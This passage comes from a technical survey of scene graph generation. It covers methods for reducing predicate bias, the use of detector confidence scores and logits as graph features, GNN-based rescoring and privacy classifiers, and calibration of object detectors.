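The method needs no retraining. Given the true boxes and object names, it raised the mean Recall@100 of Motifs from 15.8% to 29.1%. On triplets that never occurred in training, Recall@100 rose from 14.5% to 18.2%, whereas giving rare predicates more weight in training reduced it to 0.9%. In one photograph, the original network labeled a girl as "holding" a kite that she wasn't touching, and the corrected one labeled her as "looking at" it.

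But subtraction can also discard a correct answer. Suppose the person really is riding, and the visual features raise the logit for "riding" from 2.8 to 4.0 and the logit for "holding" from 0.5 to 1.9. "Riding" still has a much higher logit, but subtraction selects "holding" because it gained more (1.4 against 1.2). Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) later found, in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Unbiased Scene Graph Generation*, that the method reduced the ordinary Recall@100 of Motifs from 67.3% to 51.2%. Tang and colleagues attribute such losses largely to answers like "standing on" where the annotator had written "on". If so, many of the losses are harmless.

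In one version of the network, the subtraction removes some visual evidence along with the guess from names. This version adds up contributions from the features of the two objects, their names, and the features of the image region that encloses both. The second run keeps the last two contributions, so the subtraction cancels them exactly. The enclosing region shows how the objects meet, which is often the best evidence for a relation.

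### Correcting for what annotators leave out

*Recovering the Unbiased Scene Graphs from the Biased Ones* (Chiou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) corrects predictions for annotators' habit of leaving out some true relations. Someone labelling a parked car will probably write that it is "on" the street rather than "parked on" it, although both are true. Training treats the missing label as a sign that "parked on" is false, so the network learns to underestimate its probability. The paper divides each predicted probability by the predicate's label frequency, the share of true cases that annotators recorded. If the network gives "on" 0.30 and "parked on" 0.06, and the label frequencies are 0.6 and 0.1, the corrected values are 0.5 and 0.6, so "parked on" now ranks higher.

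The true label frequencies are unknown, so the method estimates them during training from the average probability that the network gives a predicate on examples with that label. It assumes that annotators omit a given predicate at random, regardless of what the image looks like.

Chiou and colleagues compared this correction with total direct effect on the same network. They supplied the true boxes and names, and allowed several predicates per pair. The figures are Recall@50, averaged over the predicates in each group:

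| Method | 15 most common predicates | 20 in the middle | 15 rarest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motifs | 65.9% | 30.0% | 3.3% |
| Motifs with total direct effect | 48.3% | 34.9% | 1.8% |
| Motifs with label-frequency correction | 61.9% | 42.8% | 31.8% |

Total direct effect helped the middle group but not the rarest predicates, which the label-frequency correction improved almost tenfold.

In one of the paper's examples, Motifs predicted that a fork was "on" a plate when it was not. Chiou and colleagues attribute the error to the many forks on plates in the training data. After the correction, the network gave the right relation, "near". But the correction uses the same divisors for every photograph, so it adds no information about where this fork was. It would shift the scores in the same direction for a fork that was on a plate.

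A network that predicts more specific predicates isn't necessarily using the image more, either. The correction also changed "car, on, street" to "car, parked on, street", which matched the annotation. But a network could guess "parked on" from the words "car" and "street" too, and would then be wrong about a car in moving traffic.

### Raising mean recall without vision

Mean recall is the usual evidence that a method has overcome this bias, but Li and colleagues showed that guessing from object names can raise it too. In Visual Genome, "on" joins more than 4,000 pairs of object names, while "flying in" joins only two: kites with snow, and planes with planes. Li and colleagues replaced the predicate predicted by Motifs with "flying in" wherever either pair occurred, without consulting the image. Mean Recall@100 rose from 17.2% to 18.4%. Doing the same for five more predicates with few possible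 pairs, including "says" and "parked on", raised it to 22.9%.

They then built a predictor from statistics alone. The baseline of Zellers and colleagues looks up the most common predicate for a pair of names. The new predictor instead looks up which subjects and objects are typical of each predicate, so "car" counts strongly in favour of "parked on". Its mean Recall@100 was 33.9%, compared with 28.7% for Motifs with total direct effect. The new predictor's ordinary recall was only 19.4%, so reporting both measures would have revealed this weakness.

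Li and colleagues also proposed a measure that ranks each predicate's predictions separately and gives more weight to predicates that join many different pairs of objects. The statistics-only predictor scored 31.4% on this measure, about the same as uncorrected Motifs at 31.0%. Total direct effect reached 37.7%, so its gains don't come only from predicates that are easy to guess.

Neau points out that recall also rewards guessing which pairs of objects an annotator would bother to describe. The *RelateAnything* model has a separate score for this, so the effect of the guess can be measured. Including the score improved recall on benchmarks made from ordinary annotations, but it made the model worse at telling true relations from false ones on SpatialSense, where people had also marked false relations.

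### Demanding evidence for each edge

CAGE-SGG, the method by Guang and colleagues that alters the evidence for each proposed relation, combines three scores: s for the original image, s⁻ after the alteration, and s⁰ after an irrelevant change, such as a new background. The type of predicate determines what to alter. For "on", the method disturbs contact and relative height, and for "in front of" it disturbs depth. The final score is

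ŝ = s + a × [softplus(s − s⁻) − b × |s − s⁰|]

where a and b are fixed weights and softplus(t) = ln(1 + e^t), a smooth function that is always positive. Take two proposals of "cup on table", both with s = 2.0 and both unaffected by a new background, and let a = 1. If breaking the contact reduces the first score to −1.0, the bonus is softplus(3.0) = 3.05 and the final score is 5.05. If the second score only falls to 1.8, the bonus is 0.80 and the final score is 2.80. The supported relation now ranks well above the unsupported one, but the unsupported one has also gained. The test therefore changes the ranking, and an unsupported edge disappears only if the cut-off is high enough.

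Guang and colleagues tested the method on common pairs of objects in uncommon relations, such as a person and a horse when the person isn't riding it. The method was right 63.8% of the time, compared with 54.1% for the best competitor and 41.7% for Motifs. This is their most relevant result, because guessing from object names should fail on such images. They also report that 12.8% of the method's confident predictions were "hallucinations", compared with 20.7% for the best competitor. This is weaker evidence, because they counted a prediction as a hallucination if it failed a counterfactual check, and the method was trained to pass checks of that kind.

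The choice of intervention matters for the same reason. Hiding the table should lower the score of "cup on table" even in a network that guesses from names, because the network can no longer detect the table. Changing only the arrangement of the objects, while leaving both recognisable, is a better test of whether the network uses that arrangement. In the paper's comparison, disturbing the geometry worked better than masking objects, and a mixture of interventions matched to the predicate worked best.

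### Priors as evidence

Biswas and Ji (2022), in *Probabilistic Debiasing of Scene Graphs*, defend the use of object names. In their view, a network trained mostly on frequent pairs forgets what is typical of rarer ones, and the remedy is to put that knowledge back. They combine it with the network's output by Bayes' rule. Leaving aside uncertainty about the objects, they choose the predicate R with the largest value of

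P(R | image) / P(R) × P(R | subject, object)

The first term is the network's probability, the second is the predicate's overall frequency, and the third is the entry in the frequency table. This is a reasonable way to treat a blurred or half-hidden rider, since a person who sees only a head and shoulders moving above a bicycle would also assume that someone is riding it.

The same formula can override good visual evidence. Suppose the network gives the person beside the bicycle a score of 0.5 for "near" and 0.2 for "riding", and the overall frequencies of the two predicates are 0.10 and 0.05. With the invented table above, "near" gets 0.5 / 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.5 and "riding" gets 0.2 / 0.05 × 0.60 = 2.4, so "riding" scores higher. The formula also partly counts the same evidence twice, because the networks in these experiments had already used the object names.

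For VCTree, another widely used network, the method raised mean Recall@100 from 16.6% to 30.7%, while ordinary recall fell from 67.2% to 61.0%. Both tests supplied true boxes and names. For combinations that had never occurred in training, Recall@100 fell from 6.0% to 2.3%. Applying the table only to pairs where its prediction was fairly definite restored this to 6.1%, but mean recall then reached only 22.7%. Priors are thus often right about ordinary scenes but least reliable in unusual ones, where a reader most needs an accurate graph.

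### What an edge asserts

An edge labelled "riding" means that a relation predictor ranked "riding" first for two objects, given their names, their pixels and any corrections the developers applied. The label doesn't show how much the pixels contributed, which can differ from edge to edge. If the predictor outputs "riding" for a person standing beside a bicycle, the edge accurately records that output but misdescribes the image. Even if the person is riding and the edge is correct, the predictor may have produced it for the same reason as the incorrect one.

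Comparing an edge with the frequency table gives a first indication of whether the network relied only on that table. If an uncorrected network predicts something other than the most common predicate for a pair, it must have used other information. Agreement with the table is ambiguous, because the image and the table can both lead to "riding". To find out which one did, an investigator has to keep the object names fixed, change how the objects are arranged, and see whether the predicate changes. For a corrected network, even a rare predicate is ambiguous, since "parked on" may have ranked first only because the program divided its score by a small number.

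## Confidence scores and logits as graph features

A node labelled "bicycle" doesn't show the model scores that produced the label, so many systems attach these scores, or figures calculated from them, to the graph's nodes and edges. These numbers often improve predictions, but only some researchers have tested whether the graph itself also helps.

### Numbers for a single node

The simplest choice is the top score. It distinguishes strong detections from weak ones, but it doesn't show what the alternatives were. The margin, which is the top score minus the second-highest, shows how close the runner-up came. Entropy measures how widely the scores are spread over all the classes:

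H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the score for class i. Entropy is zero when one class has the whole score and highest when all classes have equal scores.

Two invented boxes show how these measures can disagree:

| Scores | Top score | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| bicycle 0.52, motorcycle 0.47, one other class 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| bicycle 0.52, 48 other classes 0.01 each | 0.52 | 0.51 | 2.55 |

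The first box is more doubtful by margin, but the second is more doubtful by entropy. The classifier has almost narrowed the first box down to two kinds of vehicle, while in the second it has one leading class and no clear alternative. All three numbers would be the same if "giraffe" had scored 0.47 instead of "motorcycle", because none of them records which class came second. The full score vector keeps this information but needs one number per class, which means 80 numbers per node for a detector trained on COCO.

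Softmax scores still lose something that the logits contain. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the scores unchanged. The logits (5, 3, 1) and (2, 0, −2) differ by 3 in every class and therefore produce identical scores. The lost information is their overall level, which the log-sum-exp measures:

LSE = ln Σ e^(zᵢ)

where zᵢ is the logit for class i.

| | Logits (5, 3, 1) | Logits (2, 0, −2) |
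|---|---|---|
| Softmax scores | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 |
| Margin | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Entropy | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Log-sum-exp | 5.14 | 2.14 |
| Separate sigmoids | 0.993, 0.953, 0.731 | 0.881, 0.500, 0.119 |

Softmax loses only the log-sum-exp (LSE). Since zᵢ = ln pᵢ + LSE, adding the LSE to the log of each score recovers all the logits. In the first column, for example, ln 0.867 is about −0.14, and adding the LSE of 5.14 gives the logit of 5.

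The overall level of the logits, which softmax discards, may not be worth keeping. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for softmax, depends only on the confidence scores, so it is the same for both sets of logits. Training therefore does not directly make the overall level meaningful. The level might still be lower for blurred or unfamiliar objects, but someone would have to test this for each network.

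Detectors that apply a separate sigmoid to each class don't have this problem, as the last row of the table shows. Each logit can be recovered from its own score by z = ln(p/(1 − p)). Rounding can still make different logits indistinguishable, since logits of 8 and 10 both give a score of 1.00 to two decimal places. Many detectors also report only the winning class, so the other logits are lost whatever function produced the scores.

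A graph can also have one node per class instead of one per object. Each node then holds the number of detections of that class, or the average or maximum of their scores. With any of these, different sets of detections can give the same value. Two person detections with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average as two with scores of 0.5, and a detection scoring 0.61 adds as much as one scoring 0.99 to a count of detections above 0.6.

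### Scores in place of labels

In *Object-Centric Diagnosis of Visual Reasoning*, Yang, Mao and colleagues (2020) measured what a system gains by keeping the scores when it answers questions about photographs. An earlier system, NS-VQA, turned the photograph into a scene graph and the question into a short program that searched the graph. It kept only the top label for each object, attribute and relation. The new system kept scores for all 1,703 object categories and 618 attributes on every node, and for all 311 relations on every pair of objects.

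Suppose the question is about the colour of a streetlight above a man. The program finds the streetlights and the men, keeps the streetlights that are above a man, and reads off the colour. If the graph stores only each object's top label and the streetlight is labelled "pole", the search fails at the first step, even if "streetlight" was a close second. With scores, the program can select every object that scores relatively high for "streetlight", whatever its top label is. The cut-off was 5.0, so the scores could exceed 1 and were probably logits.

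The researchers removed the system's parts one by one. The grounding figures below measure how well the objects the program finally selected matched the ones people had marked as relevant.

| Version | Accuracy | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Top labels only | 40.5% | 29.6% |
| Scores instead of labels | 43.9% | 42.2% |
| Scores, with training on each step of the program | 58.5% | 52.6% |
| Labels from a human-made scene graph | 95.3% | 86.5% |

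Keeping the scores improved accuracy by only 3.4 points but grounding by 12.6, so the system more often based its answers on the right objects. This comparison is good evidence that the scores are useful because it changes them but keeps the graph. The last row shows that perception was a much bigger problem than the search, as the network that built the graphs was poor at finding objects, with an average precision of 4.85%.

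Training on each step improved accuracy the most, but it also changed what the scores describe. The training signal passed back through the scores and adjusted the network that produced them, to make the program's steps give the right results. A high score for "streetlight" then reflects what helped to answer questions as well as what the original network had learned about streetlights.

### Rescoring a detector from its own report

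Scores can also help correct other scores. In *Seeing without Looking* (Pato, Negrinho and Aguiar, 2019), a second network revised a detector's confidence scores without access to the image. Its input for each detection was 85 numbers: the score, 80 to indicate the class, and four for the position and size of the box. The network processed the detections as a sequence in both directions, and an attention mechanism let it use information from all the other detections when revising each score. Attention links every pair of detections, much as in a fully connected graph, but the model is not a graph neural network.

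Only the detections' scores changed, not their boxes or labels. To measure how much rescoring could help, Pato and colleagues first used the human annotations to give every detection the score that would most improve average precision. This raised the average precision of a strong detector on COCO from 42.1% to 55.8%, which means that many of the detector's errors were in how it ranked detections. The trained network rescored the detections without the annotations and reached 42.8%.

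They also trained the network on parts of the information:

| Information about each detection | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Original detector, no rescoring | 42.1% |
| Score, class and position | 42.8% |
| Score and class | 42.4% |
| Score and position | 42.3% |
| Score only | 42.2% |
| Class and position | 39.9% |

Without the original scores, rescoring made the detector worse. Knowing which objects appear together, and where, adds a little to the detector's own confidence but cannot replace it. The structure of the rescorer mattered less. A version with attention but no sequential processing reached 42.6% with about a thirtieth of the parameters.

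In the images with the largest changes, the network lowered the scores of a second tie on the same man, a rock labelled as a sheep, the moon labelled as a frisbee, and a sink and a toilet near a horse. It also lowered scores in crowded scenes, such as a photograph of a car park where annotators had marked only 15 of hundreds of vehicles. Unmarked cars count as false alarms, so giving them low scores can raise average precision. The new scores are therefore partly predictions of what annotators mark.

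The training target also changed what the scores mean. For a correct detection, the target was the overlap between its box and the annotated one, and for a false detection it was zero. A rescored value of 0.7 is therefore an estimate of overlap rather than the detector's confidence in the label, though both range from 0 to 1 and would look the same on a node.

### One node per class

*OD-GCN* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) uses an actual graph for the same purpose. Each node is a COCO category, and each edge records how often one category appears in training images that contain another. If 8 training images contain a cat and 4 of those also contain a dog, the edge from "cat" to "dog" has a weight of 0.5. For each new image, every node receives the highest softmax score for its class across all boxes. Liu and colleagues chose the maximum because sums and averages depend on the number of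 boxes, whereas the maximum indicates how strongly the detector supports the class being present somewhere in the image.

Each layer of the network then computes

H′ = ReLU((αD⁻¹A + I)HW) + B

where H holds the nodes' current numbers, A the edge weights, and I the identity matrix, which preserves each node's own numbers. D⁻¹ keeps nodes with many neighbours from dominating, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. W, B and α are learned, and α controls how much the neighbours count. The output is one weight per class, by which the program multiplies the scores of that class in every box.

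In the paper's illustration, a detector classifies the background as desert with high confidence but scores an animal in it 0.34 for "fish" and 0.25 for "lizard". If the weights for these classes were 0.6 and 1.1, the products would be 0.20 and 0.28, and the label would change to "lizard". Each class's weight applies to every box, so the method can't lower the score of one doubtful fish without also lowering the score of a clearly visible one. Since the method starts from softmax scores, it would treat the logits (5, 3, 1) and (2, 0, −2) alike.

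Average precision rose from 22.5% to 25.8% over five single-stage detectors, and from 22.8% to 24.0% over three two-stage detectors. Liu and colleagues note that α usually ended up between 0.1 and 0.5 and take this as proof that the graph works. These values show that the trained network used information from neighbouring nodes, but not how much that information contributed to the improvement. With α fixed at zero, the network could still have adjusted each class according to its own top score and a learned offset, and the paper does not report results for that case.

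Both rescoring methods treat an object that doesn't fit its surroundings as a probable mistake. Detecting objects that really are out of context involves drawing the opposite conclusion from much the same evidence. A toilet detected beside a horse may be a false detection or a real toilet in a field, and the class names and positions are the same in either case. A high original score favours the second explanation, which is a good reason to keep that score on the node after a second network has lowered it.

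### Objects that stay in place

Context is more reliable where the arrangement of objects never changes. Lall and Liu (2025), in *Enhancing Egocentric Object Detection in Static Environments using Graph-based Spatial Anomaly Detection*, used video from a camera on a participant's glasses in a ship's bridge simulator, where the panels and instruments stayed in place as the view moved. Each node in their graph held an object's label and the centre, width and height of its bounding box. Edges connected each object to its nearest neighbours and recorded distance, direction, overlap and relative size.

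Lall and Liu created training examples by replacing some labels in correctly labelled frames with random ones and shifting the boxes slightly. They trained a GNN on these examples to identify wrong labels and propose replacements. The GNN distinguished valid from invalid labels about 98% of the time when each altered frame had at most one wrong label. Connecting each object to a few neighbours generally worked better than connecting it to all of them. The corrections raised average precision at an overlap threshold of 0.5 by up to 4% when applied to the output of two detectors, YOLOv7 and RT-DETR.

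The nodes contained no confidence scores, so the network received the same input whether the detector had identified an instrument with a score of 0.95 or 0.35, although the label with the lower score is more likely to need correcting. Lall and Liu varied the number of neighbours and of wrong labels but did not compare the GNN with a model that had no graph. Their published equations combine only node features, so it is unclear whether the edge measurements affected the result.

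A graph corrected in this way describes both the usual layout and the current view. If someone swapped two instruments, the detector might label both correctly, and the GNN might then change the labels to match the old arrangement.

### Privacy classifiers with and without the graph

The most thorough comparison between a graph and its input features concerns photographs that people might not want to share. *Content-based Graph Privacy Advisor* (Stoidis and Cavallaro, 2022) used a GNN to classify images as private or public. Its graph had one node for each object category, which held the number of objects detected in that category, and two nodes for "private" and "public". A separate network scored the image for 365 types of scene, such as bathrooms or beaches. A small trained layer condensed those logits into two numbers, one for each privacy node.

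The detector's confidence scores affected this graph only through a threshold of 0.8. A person detected with a score of 0.79 did not appear in the graph, while one with a score of 0.81 counted in full.

Stoidis and Cavallaro tried several sets of edges with the same features:

| Edges | Accuracy | F1 score for private images |
|---|---|---|
| Objects that occur together | 83.3% | 0.598 |
| Frequency of each object in private and public images | 83.2% | 0.593 |
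| All edges equal to one | 81.5% | 0.585 |
| Random values | 80.4% | 0.543 |

Labelling every image public would have scored 75.8%. The graph with random edges scored 4.6 points higher, and meaningful edges added another 2.9. Removing features had a similar effect, as the model reached 80.7% with object counts alone and 81.5% with scene information alone. In this first study, the edges seemed to contribute modestly.

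Three years later, Xompero and Cavallaro (2025), in *Learning Privacy from Visual Entities*, re-examined the model, which one of them had helped to design. They found that the original program had built its edge matrix incorrectly, so the edges did not connect objects that occur together. The first row of the table above therefore probably doesn't measure what its label suggests. They corrected the matrix and tested the model with a scene layer they had trained beforehand and kept fixed. The model put every image in the same class because no edge connected the objects to the two privacy nodes. It worked again when they used an older system's edges between objects and privacy nodes.

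They then compared this repaired model with simpler ones. The scene layer alone has just 732 trainable parameters, two for each type of scene and two constants. Another model was a small ordinary network that received only the object counts. The figures are for balanced accuracy, the average of the share of private images and the share of public images that a model classifies correctly, on two collections of photographs:

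| Model | Trained parameters | Image Privacy Dataset | PrivacyAlert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph model with counts and scene logits | 14,134 | 81.08% | 75.43% |
| Scene layer alone | 732 | 80.45% | 75.39% |
| Ordinary network with counts | 1,906 | 74.65% | 73.78% |

The graph and the object counts together added 0.63 points on one collection and 0.04 on the other. Xompero and Cavallaro trained each model from a single random starting point, so differences this small may be due to chance. A standard classifier that used features from the same scene network but no graph did better than all three, with 83.08% and 78.48%.

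Another test, on PrivacyAlert, supports this. A smaller version of the graph model reached 73.7%, but it labelled every image public when the researchers replaced its two scene numbers with zeros. The detector found at most one type of object in about 70% of the images in PrivacyAlert and 80% in the other collection, so for most images a graph of objects that occur together was of no use.

These results matter for explanation because designers chose graphs partly so that people could understand the classifier. An edge from "person" to "private" looks like a reason for the classifier's decision. But if almost all of the accuracy comes from the scene logits, that edge describes a part of the model that contributes little to accuracy. The comparison doesn't quite prove that the edge is unimportant for individual images, because two models can be equally accurate and still decide differently.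 Showing that the edge mattered for a particular photograph would require removing it and finding that the decision changed.

### A case where relations helped

Despite the privacy results, graph structure can help in other tasks. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, found that it helped a lot in one task and not at all in another. Their system monitors a robot arm and raises an alarm when something goes wrong. The nodes represent the objects and the robot's hand, and store positions and velocities instead of confidence scores. The edges store the distance and direction between each pair. A GNN combined with a transformer learns from successful runs to predict where everything will move next, and the system treats a large prediction error as a sign of failure.

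One version of the system had no graph and received each object's trajectory separately. Another used general image features. Rolland and colleagues compared them by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 100% for perfect detection of failures and 0% for detection no better than chance:

| Input | Setting a table | Sorting waste on a conveyor belt |
|---|---|---|
| Image features | 0.0% | 16.7% |
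| Separate trajectories | 49.3% | 56.5% |
| Graph | 73.1% | 53.1% |

The difference probably comes from the kind of failure in each task. When a robot sets a table, it can move a cup normally and still put it in the wrong place relative to the plate. In waste sorting, most failures involve a single object on an unusual path, which can be detected without comparing it to other objects. The graph caught more failures in this task (81.8% against 58.7%) but also raised more false alarms, so the overall result was slightly worse.

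The graph version also received velocities and was trained with an extra penalty for wrong distances between objects. Some of its 24-point advantage in table setting may therefore come from these additions rather than from the edges.

Rolland and colleagues also tested a method with no neural network. It measures how far each object strays from the nearest successful trajectory and how much the correlations between the objects' movements differ from normal. Its best correlation coefficients averaged 75% and 72% over the two collections of tasks, compared with 49% and 63% for the GNN. Relations between objects were useful, but a simple comparison of pairs made better use of them than the GNN did.

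### What an improved prediction shows

When a second model predicts better with a detector's scores than without them, the scores must contain relevant information. Pato and colleagues found that average precision fell by nearly three points when their network did not receive the original scores. But scores can help a model predict a detector's errors without explaining why the detector makes them.

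The edges are even less likely to describe the detector. The two-stage detectors that Pato and colleagues used classify each region without using the labels of other regions, and the detections affect each other only when the program removes duplicates. An object's surroundings can still influence its label through the pixels, as the experiments with replaced backgrounds showed. But if a rescorer lowers the score for "frisbee" because the image also contains a zebra, the link between those two labels is in the rescorer, not the detector.

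The rescorers also improved detectors they had not been trained on. Pato and colleagues trained one rescorer on the output of the weakest of their four detectors, and it improved the strongest by 0.5 points. A rescorer trained on the strongest detector's own output improved it by 0.7 points. Much of what the first rescorer learned must therefore concern ordinary scenes, annotators' habits or errors that many detectors share. This is useful for correcting detections, but it can't explain why a particular detector made a mistake.

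A model can even score well on accuracy while making poor use of the image. Yang, Mao and colleagues scored question-answering models for grounding, or how likely they were to rely on the objects that the question was about. LXMERT answered 60.3% of the test questions correctly but had the lowest grounding score, 21.3%. NS-VQA, with its graph of bare labels, answered only 28.8% correctly but scored 29.6% for grounding.

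In the street image, a rescorer might use the bicycle beneath the person to raise the person's score from 0.46 to 0.71. With a threshold of 0.5, the person would now appear in the graph. The graph would then describe the street more accurately but the detector less accurately, because the detector's own score for the person was below the threshold. Storing both scores in the node, each labelled with the model that produced it, avoids this confusion. Testing whether the bicycle also influenced the detector would require editing the bicycle out of the photograph, running the detector again and comparing the new score for the person with the original 0.46.

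## What a score on a node or an edge means

If a graph stores a detector's score of 0.46 beside the label "person", people will probably read it as a 46% chance that a person is there. That reading is right only if the detector is calibrated, which means that about 80% of the detections it scores 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other score. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, explains that calibration only makes sense for groups of predictions, because a single prediction is either right or wrong, and a score of 0.7 is therefore always off by 0.3 or 0.7. Ten predictions with a score of 0.7 are perfectly calibrated if seven of them are correct.

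### Detection expected calibration error

*Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) introduced the usual measure for detectors, the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE). It sorts detections into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with its precision, the share of its detections that are correct. Campi, Tondo and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging*, write it as

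D-ECE = Σ (|Bᵢ| / N) × |prec(Bᵢ) − conf(Bᵢ)|

where |Bᵢ| is the number of detections in bin i, N is the total number of detections, and prec and conf are the bin's precision and average score. Here is an invented example with 100 detections and three bins:

| Scores | Detections | Correct | Average score | Precision | Gap | Gap × share of detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 50 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
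| 0.33 to 0.67 | 30 | 18 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 20 | 14 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The D-ECE is 0.07. The detector is too cautious in the middle bin and overconfident in the top one.

Errors within a bin can still cancel out. Suppose a bin holds ten nearby cars and ten distant ones, all with a score of 0.8. If all the nearby cars and six of the distant ones are correct, the bin's precision is 0.8 and the gap is zero, although the score is too low for the nearby cars (1.0) and too high for the distant ones (0.6). The 2020 paper therefore also binned detections by the position and size of their boxes. This requires much more data, so Campi and colleagues, who had a small dataset, used only the scores.

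### Why detectors are harder to calibrate than classifiers

A classifier gives one answer per image, which either matches the label or doesn't. To be correct, a detection must also have a box that overlaps the annotated box enough, so the same detection can be correct at an overlap threshold of 0.5 and wrong at 0.75. A score of 0.8 therefore has no fixed meaning unless the threshold is stated.

Small objects make this worse. If an 8-by-8-pixel box is 3 pixels too far left, its overlap with the true box is 0.45, which counts as a miss at the usual threshold. An 80-by-80-pixel box with the same shift has an overlap of 0.93. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a paper on finding tiny people in infrared images from drones, replaces overlap with a measure of distance between boxes that doesn't depend on their size.

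Most of a detector's candidates are background and score close to zero, and including them can make the D-ECE look much better. Suppose the example above also counted 900 candidates with a score of 0.01, of which nine were correct. The upper two bins would then hold only 5% of the detections, and the D-ECE would fall from 0.07 to 0.007. The gaps in those two bins would stay the same, so the scores in a graph of the high-scoring detections would be no more reliable.

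An object that the detector misses has no score, so it doesn't affect the D-ECE. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) notes that detectors provide no probability that a region is empty. A missing node in a graph therefore doesn't come with a probability that nothing was there. The paper used the scores of two detectors as a substitute for this probability. A correction fitted to test regions of one size reduced the calibration error from 0.99 to 0.002, but for other sizes the error was about as high as before the correction.

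### Correcting scores after training

Developers can correct a detector's scores without retraining it. They run the detector on labelled images it hasn't trained on and fit a function from the original scores to the observed success rates. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one constant. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down.

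Kuzucu and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, found that these corrections, which take little computation, worked better than methods that build calibration into training. On COCO, isotonic regression beat the best such method by more than 7 points of D-ECE. They also criticised earlier comparisons for evaluating different sets of detections and ignoring missed objects.

Penquitt and colleagues measured the calibration of six detectors at an overlap threshold of 0.5 and fitted the corrections by five-fold cross-validation, with one correction per detector and dataset. These are the calibration errors on COCO:

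| Detector | Original scores | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-L | 0.098 | 0.0080 | 0.0017 |
| YOLOv8-World v2 | 0.068 | 0.021 | 0.0011 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.030 | 0.0044 | 0.0002 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.015 | 0.0039 | 0.0002 |
| OWL-ViT | 0.014 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.010 | 0.0042 | 0.0002 |

Isotonic regression was also best on the other three datasets. But the corrections used the original annotations, which leave out many objects. A corrected score of 0.8 therefore means that about 80% of detections with that score match an annotation, and the share that match a real object is probably higher.

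Isotonic regression can also produce unjustified certainty. If every calibration prediction in its highest step happens to be correct, it gives that step a score of exactly 1. *Beyond ECE* (2026) tested classifiers on 15 tabular datasets and found risky overconfidence in 6 of them with the original scores, 11 after isotonic regression and 3 after Platt scaling. Detectors usually have more calibration data, but a score of 1.00 on a node is still somewhat suspect.

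These corrections usually apply only to the top label. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that detectors' highest class probabilities were fairly well calibrated but the others were not. If a node shows "bicycle 0.52, motorcycle 0.47", perhaps only the 0.52 is reliable.

### When annotators disagree

Calibration compares scores with correct answers, but experts sometimes disagree about which answer is correct. *Calibrating Probabilistic Object Detectors with Annotator Disagreement* (2026) observes that existing detectors all assume a single ground truth, in training or in evaluation.

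Campi and colleagues studied this with 100 microscope images of organoids, small clusters of cells grown from patients' tumours. Two experts marked the healthy organoids, working separately on 80 images and together on the other 20, which served as the test set. When they worked separately, one expert marked about 60 organoids per image and the other about 40, and the F1 score between their markings was only 0.63.

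The researchers compared two groups of 20 detectors. In one group, each detector trained on a random mixture of both experts' labels. In the other, ten detectors trained on each expert's labels. Each group's final score for an object was the average over all 20 detectors, with zero for any detector that didn't find it. If all ten detectors trained on one expert's labels score an organoid 0.9 and the other ten don't find it, the final score is 0.45, which reflects the experts' disagreement. The D-ECE was 0.08 for the group trained on separate labels and 0.15 for the group trained on mixed labels, while average precision was similar. The result is promising, but two experts and 20 test images are too few to settle how to train detectors in general.

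Taking a majority vote among annotators can make calibration look better than it is. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* with an artificial classification dataset. For the ambiguous examples, 70% of annotators would choose one class and 30% another, so the majority label was always the first class. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error against majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the error against individual annotators' labels from 6.26% to 9.64%. It had pushed the scores towards 1 when they should have been near 0.7. On real and simulated annotations, fitting a correction to the full range of annotators' answers reduced the error by 55% to 87% compared with ordinary temperature scaling. A simpler version that used one randomly chosen annotation per example worked about as well as using all of them.

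Penquitt and colleagues made a similar comparison for detectors, using the answers of at least 11 annotators per object. They measured the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that must move between classes to make two distributions equal. If 8 of 11 annotators choose "bicycle" and 3 choose "motorcycle", while a detector gives "bicycle" 0.98 and "motorcycle" 0.02, the distance is 0.25. For correctly located objects in COCO, the average distance ranged from 0.25 for Faster R-CNN to 0.75 for OWL-ViT.

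After isotonic regression, OWL-ViT also had the lowest calibration error in the table above. Its scores were right on average over all detections, but far from the annotators' answers on the objects it had found. Part of that distance may come from the conversion to probabilities, because most of these detectors don't output a probability for "background" and Penquitt and colleagues had to construct one. Training on the annotators' distributions helped only a little. It reduced RT-DETR's calibration error on COCO from 3% to 2.4%.

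### How uncertainty adds up along a triplet

A triplet is correct only if its subject, predicate and object are all correct. If each is correct 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the triplet is correct 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the time. With dependent errors, that figure can be as low as 70%, if no two errors ever occur in the same triplet, or as high as 90%, if all three always occur together.

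Errors in the two object names and the predicate probably coincide fairly often. A dark or blurred part of the image can affect both objects and the relation between them, and the relation network receives the object names, so a wrong name can lead to a wrong predicate. Ranking methods usually multiply the scores for the two objects and the predicate, but because of these shared errors, the product isn't a calibrated probability for the triplet even if each score is calibrated. To find the probability that corresponds to a given product, someone would have to measure how often triplets with that product are correct.

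### Conformal scene graphs

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of labels that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, called the coverage. *Conformal Prediction and MLLM aided Uncertainty Quantification in Scene Graph Generation* (Nag, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) applied it to five existing methods on VG150, with target coverage of 95% for object labels and 90% for predicates.

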